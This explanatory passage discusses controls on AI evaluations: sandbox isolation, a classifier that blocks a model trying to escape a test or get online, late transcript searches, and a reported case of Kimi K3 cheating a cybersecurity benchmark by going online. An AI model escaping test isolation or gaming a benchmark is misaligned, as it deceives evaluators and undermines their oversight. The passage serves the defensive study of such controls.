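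Anthropic now runs evaluations by default in a sandbox without internet access and verifies the isolation before each one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. When it detects either, software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This layer can detect, decide and act without relying on the isolation having worked, so an analyst could consider crediting it separately once the company had measured how often it misses.

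Searching the records afterwards cannot replace an automated control, because it finds incidents only after they have happened. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that had also been online. The company found the fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The wider search is good evidence of how often such incidents had occurred.

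Isolation also has a drawback, because a developer that never tests a model on live websites may first learn from its customers how it behaves there. Isolation also can't protect work that needs the web, such as much of what Anthropic's staff and customers do with Claude. The security firm Frontier Security studied a test that Kimi K3 cheated on by going online, and its advice suits this work too. Paganini reports in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that the firm recommends denying network access by default instead of listing forbidden destinations, and auditing the commands and traffic themselves. An agent that needs three websites could then reach only those three. If one of its tasks is to submit forms to a government office, software can hold each form until a person approves it. This control again relies on an operator, who needs clear criteria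 and few enough forms to read every one.
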